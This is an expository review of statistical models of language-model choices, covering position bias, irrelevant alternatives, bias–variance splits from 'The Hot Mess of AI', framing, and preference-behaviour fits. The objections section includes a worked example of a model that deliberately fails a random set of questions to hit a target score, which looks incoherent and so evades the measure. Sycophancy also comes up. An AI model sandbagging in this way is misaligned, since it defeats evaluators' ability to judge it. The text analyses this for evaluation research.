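An evaluator can reconcile most of these predictions with the results by supposing that the values changed between tests, but values that change with every test don't help predict the next result.

### Costly and cheap mistakes

The portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports the first prediction. After averaging over the two orders in which each pair was presented, they found that their formula for a portfolio's value explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log-odds of the seven open-weight models. The models were less likely to choose portfolios that the formula rated worse. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's risk aversion from the same log-odds. The models also answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

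In ordinary use, a model sees the options in only one order, and position bias then breaks the link between β and the cost of a mistake. Suppose a model adds 3 logits to whichever option comes first, and the better option comes first half the time. An evaluator tests it on pairs where the better option is worth 2 logits more, fits β to the results, and uses that β to predict mistakes on other pairs:

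| Advantage of the better option | Actual rate of mistakes | Rate predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 37% | 37% |
| 4 logits | 13% | 25% |
| 10 logits | 0.05% | 6% |

The prediction for the most serious mistakes is more than a hundred times too high, because the bonus often decides close choices but almost never decides clear ones. Fitting β to the last row would make the prediction for close choices too low, at 18%. To find out how often a model makes serious mistakes, an evaluator therefore has to test it on clear choices and can't extrapolate from close ones.

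### Adding an option

Economists call the third prediction independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a standard example shows why people often violate it. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the Boltzmann rule, the commuter would now drive only a third of the time and take each bus a third of the time. A real commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other trips between the two buses.

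In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, adding a third, worse portfolio changed all twelve models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but the size of the change varied widely. On their index, where 1 means no change, the averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If every pair had shifted equally, these averages would correspond to the odds changing by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama.

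However, Llama's advantage mostly reflects the scale of its logits. They respond so weakly to value that Llama's small shift is equivalent to about 4 percentage points of return, while Gemma's large shift is equivalent to about 2. Gemma is therefore more stable when measured by how much the added portfolio distorts the apparent value of the others, even though its logits are much less stable.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, an online model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls, most of which gave Jev a short customer message and asked it to identify what the customer wanted. For each message, they recorded the odds between the right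 option and its strongest rival, then added one more option. They also repeated identical calls to subtract the ordinary variation between runs.

Every kind of added label changed the odds. On the two main sets of messages, a label from an unrelated subject received at most 0.1% of the probability but typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the rival label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. The table shows the average probabilities before and after the paraphrase was added to the list, along with the predictions of two theories. Under elimination by aspects, a chooser repeatedly picks a feature and drops the options that lack it, so two near-identical options are kept or dropped together.

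| | Right label | Rival label | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | – |
| Predicted by the Boltzmann rule | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Jev treated the paraphrase as a partial duplicate. The right label lost almost no probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the rival still had about twice as much probability as its paraphrase, even though the two mean the same thing.

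The distortion grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds between the original two typically shifted by a factor of 2.8. An evaluator who estimates values from choices between two options and uses them to predict choices from a long list would get the odds badly wrong, even if the model's assessment of the text stayed the same.

A general language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, did worse than Jev, which is a specialised product. Rajput and colleagues listed the options in a prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to the label names. Adding one option typically changed the odds by a factor of 2 to 3.

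They also found that they could satisfy the prediction by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The added options then had almost no effect, but Jev's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing the options with each other seems to help the model find the right one, so breaking the Boltzmann rule isn't necessarily a fault. But a probability from such a model describes an option relative to a particular list, so it shouldn't be compared with a probability from another list.

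### Why repeated attempts matter

A single run of a test can't check the fifth prediction, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose two models both score 50%. Model A has an even chance of solving each question on every attempt, while model B always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest.

| | Average score | Solved at least once in five tries | Solved in all five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
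| Model A | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A fails all five attempts at a question with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so it solves about 97% of questions at least once. This makes A far more worrying than B if the questions test a dangerous skill and a user can retry, but B is far more useful for work that requires a correct answer every time.

The Boltzmann rule with one β and the same values for every question predicts model A's answers. To reproduce model B's answers, an evaluator has to set the values separately for each question and give the wrong answer the higher value on half of them. This drops the assumption that the model's best option is the right answer. GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks were closer to model B's, because on most of those tasks GPT-5 either succeeded at every attempt or failed at every attempt.

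### Splitting error into bias and variance

A standard way to tell the two models apart is to split a model's error into a part that stays the same across attempts and a part that changes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to language models to find out whether their failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" that serves no goal. They write

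$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how far individual answers are from that average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Their main version applies to models that state a probability for each option. The error of one attempt is −ln f, where f is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The average answer, f̄, is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1:

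$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln f(\text{right})] = -\ln \bar f(\text{right}) + \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)]$$

The last term, the variance, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

On a question with two options, one model might alternate between giving the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another might always give it 0.3.

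1. The alternating model's average error is (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 2 = (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20.
2. The steady model's error is −ln 0.3, which is also 1.20.
3. For the alternating model, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for both options. Rescaling gives 0.5 each, so the squared bias is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.
4. The remaining 0.51 is variance, and 0.51 / 1.20 = 0.42.

| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
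|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

Error-incoherence has a simpler meaning when results are either right or wrong. If a program passes a test in a share p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a program which failed a test in one attempt would pass it in a new one. It is therefore 0.5 for model A above and 0 for model B.

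This can also be used to check the prediction that the best option is the most frequent choice. Suppose a model answers with single letters, and its error is measured by the Brier score, the squared distance from the right answer, as Hägele and colleagues also did. If the model picks the right answer with probability p and the wrong ones with probabilities qᵢ, its error is 2(1 − p) and its squared bias is (1 − p)² + Σqᵢ². When no wrong answer is more frequent than the right one, Σqᵢ² is at most p(1 − p), so the squared bias is at most 1 − p, which is half the error, and error-incoherence is at least 0.5. If error-incoherence is below 0.5, the model's most frequent answer must be wrong on some questions, which noise around the right answer cannot explain.

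### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since replaced. The tasks were GPQA, a set of hard science questions; MMLU; SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result; and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would accept being modified. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they prompted the model with ten different sets of solved examples, one set at a time, and sampled three answers for each set.

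The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. In every setting, it was higher for the groups of questions that the models reasoned about longer. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. On open-ended safety questions, which have no target to measure bias against, the answers varied more in meaning as the reasoning got longer.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and those at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups had similar average scores. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

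The pattern for model size was less regular. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions, which they sorted by difficulty using reasoning length as a stand-in. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers call this rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest group.

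They also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. In the study's terms, the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In an earlier survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

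When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from E attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, while bias did not change. In the example, averaging would bring the alternating model close to 0.5 on every question and leave the steady one at 0.3. Averaging is also of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that as models take on longer tasks, their failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. They add that a badly specified training objective is still a danger and would appear as bias.

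### Objections to the study

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. Hägele and colleagues measure bias against the benchmark's answer key. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, whether it believes the answer is right or knows it is wrong and has a reason to give it. Only in the second case is the model pursuing an unintended goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that he found the distinction unclear, since inability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He is right that it can, but an evaluator deciding whether to trust the model still needs to know which explanation is correct, and low error-incoherence doesn't show which.

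High error-incoherence doesn't rule out a consistent goal either. RobertM complains that the study assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This works if the evaluator measures the outcome the model is after, but a purposeful agent can reach the same end by different means each time. Suppose a model knows all the answers to a test of 100 questions with four options each, and aims to score exactly 50. Each time it takes the test, it chooses at random which 50 questions to fail and which wrong answers to give:

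| Model | Total score | Error-incoherence of the answers (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, fails a random 50 on purpose | 50 every time | 0.67 |
| Knows 50 answers, has a fixed misconception about each of the others | 50 every time | 0 |

This measure makes the deliberate model look incoherent and the honest one look like it is scheming. An analysis of total scores would show no variance in either model.

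RobertM also objects that the measure is a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has very high error-incoherence but hardly ever fails, so the word "incoherence" is a misleading description of its behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model would still be better than one with the proportions reversed, because its bad behaviour would not add up over time. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the authors conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The authors also revised their blog post to distinguish the make-up of the errors from their number.

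The disagreement about model size has narrowed. RobertM points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the survey and the small trained models, show a clear increase in error-incoherence. Those two are the furthest from language models in ordinary use. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

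The result on reasoning length has held up better, but its meaning is disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain it. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make almost any answer look plausible. Any solver would then vary more on its longer attempts, even on the same question. This would undermine the claim that reasoning makes models incoherent, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether a retry is likely to help could still use the correlation.

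*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance has three causes. An agent may lose track of information it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have poorly calibrated values. The post proposes restoring the lost information just before the decision, or inviting the agent to ask for more information, and counting the failures that disappear. It offers no data to support its prediction that the first cause is the most common.

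The division between bias and variance also depends on what the evaluator varies. If a model knows nothing and always answers "A", its errors are pure bias when the options stay in a fixed order. If the evaluator shuffles four options before each attempt, the model picks each answer a quarter of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues varied the solved examples in the prompt, so any consistent influence of those examples counts as variance in their results. High error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that β is low, because some of the variation may have causes that an evaluator could identify and predict.

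### Errors that favour likely text

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and this can pull their answers towards common wording even when the question has a single correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on eleven simple tasks. In each task, the procedure was the same for every item, so the probability of the text should not have mattered. These are some of GPT-4's results:

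| Task | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% |
| | The answer is an unlikely sentence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% |
| | The answer is an unlikely sentence | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The common version of its rules | 42% |
| | A rare version | 23% |

The likelihood of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it was right 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones.

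McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from Bayes' rule, and a small example shows how such errors differ from random noise. Suppose a model counts a list of 29 words. The list itself favours 29 over 30 by 4 to 1, but 30 is ten times as common in text. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.5 to 1 for 30, so the model is wrong 71% of the time and its most frequent answer is 30. Doubling β makes the model's choices more precise, but it also squares these odds, so the model is wrong 86% of the time.

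McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely text is harder for the models they tested, not that the models can't handle it. Those models are long out of date and answered without reasoning first, which the researchers acknowledge can lower accuracy considerably, so the size of the gaps shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models.

GPT-4 scored 51% on likely sentences and 13% on unlikely ones in a cipher test, so it would have scored 32% on a test with equal numbers of each. An evaluator who treated the errors as random noise would wrongly expect about 32% on any new set of sentences. A bias toward familiar text can also distort estimates of goals. If a model picks one of two descriptions because it is more familiar, a utility function fitted to its choices will assign higher utility to the outcome that description refers to.

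### Errors that depend on wording and context

Seemingly harmless changes in wording can alter a model's choices as well as its accuracy. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families, running each prompt in 20 separate trials to distinguish stable effects from random variation. Framing broadly affected the models' decisions, but the size of the effect varied greatly between families.

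The largest shifts come from *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), which asked models how much money a user should accept for an inconvenience such as a delay. Prompting in a language other than English almost always raised the sum, sometimes by up to two orders of magnitude. The study found no clear sign that the models were adjusting for differences in the cost of living.

Suppose a model's minimum acceptable offer shifts from €1 in English to €100 in another language, and the model follows both thresholds without exception. An evaluator who pools the two languages finds that the model accepts half of all offers between those sums, whatever their size. If the evaluator fits one β and one value for the inconvenience, the estimate of β is close to zero. This suggests that the model hardly cares about money and chooses almost at random, although its choices involve no randomness. An evaluator who tests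 only in English finds a high β and a confident estimate of the value, but that estimate is a hundred times too low for the other language.

It isn't always obvious which features are irrelevant. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between products of different price and quality, with cues that presented the purchase as either pleasurable or practical. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when given the pleasurable cues, but the cues changed the weights on price and quality differently in models than in people. A shopper who wants a treat may reasonably pay more, so this kind of shift could be a sensible response to what the buyer wants. We can call it an error only if we have already decided what the choice should depend on, which we can't determine from β.

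Suggestions from a user act like a position bonus that the user can place on any option. The sentence that researchers inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning in the grid experiment had a similar effect. Suppose the right answer to a two-option question is worth 2 logits more than the wrong one, and a suggestion adds 3 logits to the option it names:

| Suggestion | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
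| None | 88% |
| The right answer | 99% |
| The wrong answer | 27% |

If half of the users' suggestions are wrong, the model scores 63%. An evaluator who treats the errors as random noise will underestimate the model's score without suggestions. They will also predict a score of 63% when the user is always wrong, which is more than twice the true figure. If the evaluator is estimating goals from choices between outcomes with no right answer, they will mistake the effect of the suggestions for the model's preferences. When a suggestion adds 3 logits to an option, the model will appear to prefer that option unless it favors the alternative by more than 3 logits.

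## Which richer models describe the choices better?

If a user's suggestion adds 3 logits to an option, an evaluator can include that bonus in the decision rule and estimate it together with the values of the options. Recent statistical models do the same for other habits, such as repeating the last choice or overlooking later consequences. They predict choices better than simpler rules, but each new parameter can also wrongly explain a choice that came from the goal.

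### The Preference-Behavior Model

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts use four weights to describe what a language model values and five other parameters to describe how it chooses. They fit this Preference-Behavior Model to games of one to five rounds between a language model and a simple program. In each round, both players receive 10 tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

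In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. Two rounds remain, the program copies the language model's previous contribution, and the language model has just contributed nothing. To simplify, suppose the language model can contribute only 0 or 10 and cares only about its own tokens. If it contributes 10, it loses 4 tokens now but gains 8 in the last round, when the program also contributes 10. Abels and colleagues measure value in units of 10 tokens, so contributing is worth −0.4 now and 0.8 later.

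The table adds the five parameters one at a time:

| Parameter | What it does | Setting | Chance of contributing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, β | Sets how closely choices follow values, as in the Boltzmann rule | 5 | 88% |
| Discounting, δ | Multiplies the value of the next round by δ, that of the one after by δ², and so on | 0.8 | 77% |
| One-step planning, ω | Makes the player ignore all later rounds in a share ω of decisions | 0.25 | 61% |
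| Repetition bias, b | Adds b logits to the previous choice | 1 | 42% |
| Lapses, ε | Makes the player choose at random in a share ε of decisions | 0.1 | 43% |

With precision alone, contributing has an advantage of 0.4, so its log-odds are 5 × 0.4 = 2. Discounting cuts the advantage to −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.24. A player who looks only at the current round sees a loss of 0.4 and contributes 12% of the time, which lowers the overall figure. The complete rule is

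$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad p_r(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta q_r(a) + b R_a\big)$$

Here n is the number of options, and R is 1 for the previous choice and 0 for the others. The value q is computed from all remaining rounds in p_full and from one round in p_one. Lapses and low precision both add randomness, but they predict different mistakes. Low precision makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, while a lapse rate of 0.1 gives each of the eleven possible contributions a chance of at least 0.9%, however bad it is.

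A different goal could also produce the 43%. In some versions of the game, contributions harm the environment. Suppose the language model's contribution and the program's copy of it together do 12 units of harm, and a player with a precision of 5 and none of the other habits gives the environment a weight of 0.284 and its own tokens a weight of 0.716. For this player, the advantage of contributing is 0.716 × 0.4 − 0.284 × 1.2 ≈ −0.054, so it contributes 43% of the time.

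One choice cannot separate these accounts, but choices in a different version of the game can. If contributions help the environment instead of harming it, the player with the environmental goal contributes 96% of the time, while the player with the habits still contributes 43%. Abels and colleagues therefore used a wide range of games, varying features such as the number of rounds, the initial gap between the players' earnings and the size of the environmental effect.

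### Estimating goals and habits together

The value of an outcome depends on the language model's tokens X, the other player's tokens Y and the environmental result E:

$$U = \frac{w_M(1-s)\,X + w_M\,s\,Y + w_E\,E - w_I\,|X-Y|}{10}, \qquad w_M + w_E + |w_I| = 1$$

The material weight w_M applies to both players' tokens, and the altruism share s divides that weight between the two players. The environmental weight is w_E. The inequality weight w_I penalises inequality when it is positive and rewards it when it is negative. The environmental result does not affect anyone's earnings, so only a player who values it for its own sake has a reason to give up tokens for it.

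Abels and colleagues estimate the weights and the habits at the same time:

1. Propose a value for every weight and every habit.
2. Use the rules of the game to calculate what each possible contribution is worth under those values.
3. Turn these worths into probabilities with the choice rule.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the choices the language model actually made, then multiply by the prior.
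5. Repeat with many other proposals, keeping each in proportion to its result.

The kept proposals show which combinations fit the choices. If a selfish player who plans well and a generous player who plans badly fit equally well, both are kept, and the estimate of generosity stays suitably uncertain. The prior favours good planning and few lapses, so when the choices don't settle whether a habit or a preference was responsible, the estimate leans towards the preference.

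The three weights must sum to one because of the scale problem, since doubling all of them and halving β would leave every probability unchanged. The constraint picks one of these equivalent descriptions without excluding any preference. Only the altruism share and the exchange rates between outcomes can be inferred from choices. For example, weights of 0.25 for tokens and 0.75 for the environment mean the player would give up three tokens for one environmental unit.

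Under this constraint, raising one weight lowers the others, so a negative correlation between two estimated weights may come from the constraint rather than the language model. The constraint also makes precision (β) hard to compare between players, because a player with a small material weight needs a higher β to choose between sums of money as consistently as a player with a large one.

### Three games and fifteen choice tests

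Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 persona profiles with instructions on what to care about. One persona cared only about its own tokens, and another gave equal weight to money, equality and the environment. The instructions in 23 profiles corresponded to definite weights, and those in the last were to care about none of these things. A control condition had no persona.

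In all three games, private and shared interests conflict. In the public goods game, contributing lowers the giver's own earnings but can raise the players' combined earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock, which pays less per unit of effort as they draw more and collapses if they take too much. Each combination of model and persona played 500 scenarios of each game, including 100 that it played ten times to show how much its choices varied. The prompt stated the rule the other player followed, so the language model did not have to guess it.

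The same models and personas also took fifteen choice tests. Ten were established tests from economics and psychology, and five were new. In a typical item, the model divides tokens between itself and someone else, or chooses between keeping tokens and retiring permits to emit carbon.

The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. The last column of this table gives the average estimated weight for a persona told to care only about the environment, for whom the correct weight would be 1.

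| Setting | Correlation between instructed and estimated weights | Environmental weight of the purely environmental persona |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Fifteen choice tests | 0.83 | 0.95 |

High correlations are easier to reach here than they would be with real users, because many of the profiles are extreme, and a miser is easy to tell from an altruist. But for the material weight, instructed values of 1/3 and 1/2 led to nearly identical average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48.

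The 0.42 has several possible explanations. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in that game, or the utility function may describe their choices there badly. The choices may also have carried little information. Holding back in the common-pool game protects the stock and can raise a player's own earnings, so the same choice often serves both aims. The prior alone would give each weight an average of 1/3, so the estimate of 0.42 may partly reflect the prior.

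### Prediction inside and outside the games

To test prediction, Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted the choices in the rest. They compared it with four simpler versions:

| Preferences | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| As instructed | Full planning, almost no randomness |
| As instructed | All five parameters fitted |
| As instructed | Full planning, only precision fitted |
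| Fitted | Full planning, almost no randomness |

The complete model predicted better than the first three versions and beat the last on most measures. Its advantage over the second shows that letting the weights depart from the instructions helps even when the habits are free to adjust. But none of the four versions fits only preferences and precision, so the results don't show how much discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses add to an ordinary Boltzmann fit. That comparison matters most for judging the Boltzmann shortcut. The last version comes closest, but a few careless choices can lower its score sharply because, at its precision of 10,000, an option worth 0.001 less than the best has odds of about 1 in 22,000.

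The choice tests predicted behavior in the games poorly. Without a persona, all three models split the material weight about equally between themselves and the other person in the tests, but put nearly all of it on themselves in the games, where they also gave much less weight to the environment. Abels and colleagues then used the preferences, precision and lapse rate estimated from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, when choices have no later consequences. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted, so failure to plan ahead can't explain the gap. The wording of the games might, since each game had only one description. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar gap. Their fitted utilities predicted models' choices between outcomes but not the quality of the work the models did to bring those outcomes about.

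Results carried over better from one game to another. All the parameters fitted in one game, used without further adjustment, usually predicted choices in a second game at least as accurately as an ideal planner that knew the instructed weights. The collective-risk dilemma was the most useful game to learn from. An evaluator could therefore learn something from watching a model whose instructions are secret. But the preferences and the habits were transferred together, so the habits may account for some of the success.

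Abels and colleagues acknowledge that "joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". Their example is a low contribution, which could come from indifference to others, short-sighted planning or discounting of future benefits.

### Memory, inertia and bias

One way to learn about the decision rule is to choose a task whose goal and best strategy are known. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. It has four buttons, one of which is biased. The biased button gives red 90% of the time, and the others give red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons hidden in each round, and then names the biased one. Only this final answer counts towards the score.

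By Bayes' rule, a red result multiplies the odds of that button against any other by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a green one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one green result outweighs two reds. Guiomar and colleagues' model allows for players who weigh evidence incorrectly, using a memory parameter, λ (they write it as β, but it is unrelated to choice precision). When λ is zero, all evidence counts fully. A positive λ shrinks the weight of older results, and a negative one shrinks the weight of newer results.

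Suppose a player presses button A four times and sees red, red, red and green. If the final choices simply match the player's beliefs, the chance of naming A is as follows:

| Memory | Weights on the four results | Chance of naming A |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, λ = 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 28% |
| Forgetful, λ = 0.5 | 0.22, 0.37, 0.61, 1 | 12% |
| Stubborn, λ = −0.5 | 1, 0.61, 0.37, 0.22 | 43% |

Changing the choice precision could not turn 28% into 12%. A is still the most likely button, so lower precision moves the figure towards 25% and higher precision raises it. Memory, however, can change which button looks best.

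The rest of the rule adds further terms to each button's logit while the player is still gathering evidence:

$$\text{logit} = \kappa \times \text{remembered evidence} + \ln(\text{bias}) + \gamma \times [\text{pressed last time}] - \theta \times [\text{hidden}]$$

The sharpness κ grows as a game goes on, and the final answer has its own sharpness. The bias is a fixed preference for certain buttons, and γ is inertia, which works like the repetition bias in the games. Guiomar and colleagues fitted the parameters to 46 people as one group, to an optimal program and to language models under 36 conditions. The table gives some of the results.

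| Player | Memory, λ | Inertia, γ | Sharpness of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | −0.04 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | −0.01 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | −2.34 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | −0.05 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Optimal program | 0.00 | 0.65 | 10.5 |

At low effort, inertia multiplied GPT-5's odds of pressing the same button again by more than four. At high effort, the inertia almost vanished and the final answers followed the evidence more closely. A model with a single noise parameter would have represented both changes only as an increase in precision.

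The separate parameters also help explain where players lose points. Compared with optimal play, people's success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower because they pressed uninformative buttons and 5.8 points lower because they drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Language models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through uninformative presses and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. Reasoning improved the models' conclusions much more than their choice of buttons.

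On games left out of the fitting, the fitted rule predicted choices better for all 38 players than a baseline that used only how often each player picked each button. It gave the choices in a typical game about 540 times the probability that the baseline did, or nearly twice the probability per choice. This shows that choices depended on the evidence or the history, but not that memory and inertia are necessary. Games simulated from the fitted parameters gave stronger support, because they reproduced the losses from wrong conclusions closely (a correlation of 0.95) and those from uninformative presses less closely (0.75).

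Guiomar and colleagues also generated artificial games from the fitted parameters and refitted the rule to them. This recovered the parameters well, except for memory in players that chose almost at random. If a player's final answer barely depends on remembered evidence, we can't infer from the answers how the player remembers it. GPT-OSS-20B's extreme memory value of −2.34 at low effort is therefore not very reliable, since its sharpness was only 0.2.

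### Several goals at once

A richer model can also add detail to the goal instead of the decision rule. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied what a speaker says about a friend's bad cake. The speaker privately rates the cake from one to five stars and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The statistical model comes from research on human politeness and gives each remark three kinds of value:

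- Informational value is the log-probability that the listener works out the true rating.
- Social value is the rating that the listener ends up expecting, since people like to hear that their cake is good.
- Presentational value is how strongly the remark suggests that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

The speaker chooses among the remarks by the Boltzmann rule, using a weighted sum of information, kindness and presentation. Suppose the true rating is one star. A blunt remark leads the listener to the true rating with probability 0.8 and to an expected rating of 1.2 stars. For a vague remark, the probability is 0.25 and the expected rating is 2.5 stars. The blunt remark therefore scores ln(0.8/0.25) ≈ 1.16 higher on information and 1.3 lower on kindness. Leaving presentation aside, a speaker who weights the two equally slightly prefers the vague remark, and one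 who puts 70% of the weight on information prefers the blunt one.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Telling a model to be informative raised its informational weight, as expected. Telling it to make the listener feel good mainly raised the presentational weight, lowered the informational one and shifted the balance the model projected towards kindness. They associate this pattern with sycophancy, because the model seems to be managing how it comes across. That reading depends on the presentational term measuring what it is meant to. The term is also the most complicated of the three, and they warn that such complex models can be harder to estimate reliably.

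They also estimated the weights during training, when the source of any change in the weights was known. Two small open models placed more weight on information after training on feedback that favoured truthfulness and following instructions than after training on feedback that favoured harmlessness. The starting model still seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback. On held-out data from the commercial models, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are a weak baseline, since any method that learned anything from the choices should beat them.

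### Too much and too little

An ordinary item response curve only rises, so it can't describe a propensity that can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - l))\,\sigma(a(u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the limits of the band in which the model is likely to succeed. The factor A sets the probability of success to 1 at the middle of the band, and the slope a is larger for narrow bands so that the probability at either limit stays close to one half.

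Their example offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a very reckless one gambles on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits of the band at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion, which gives these chances with a basic slope of 1:

| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
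|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing $30 | 4% | 54% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 4% |

A success rate of 54% fits two opposite propensities, 1 and −3, and repeating the question doesn't show which one the model has. Asking a question with a band from −1 to 3 does, because a model at 1 would almost always get it right and a model at −3 would fail 96% of the time. If the band's upper limit moves to infinity, success no longer falls at high propensities and the curve becomes the ordinary one for ability, so one framework covers both propensity and ability.

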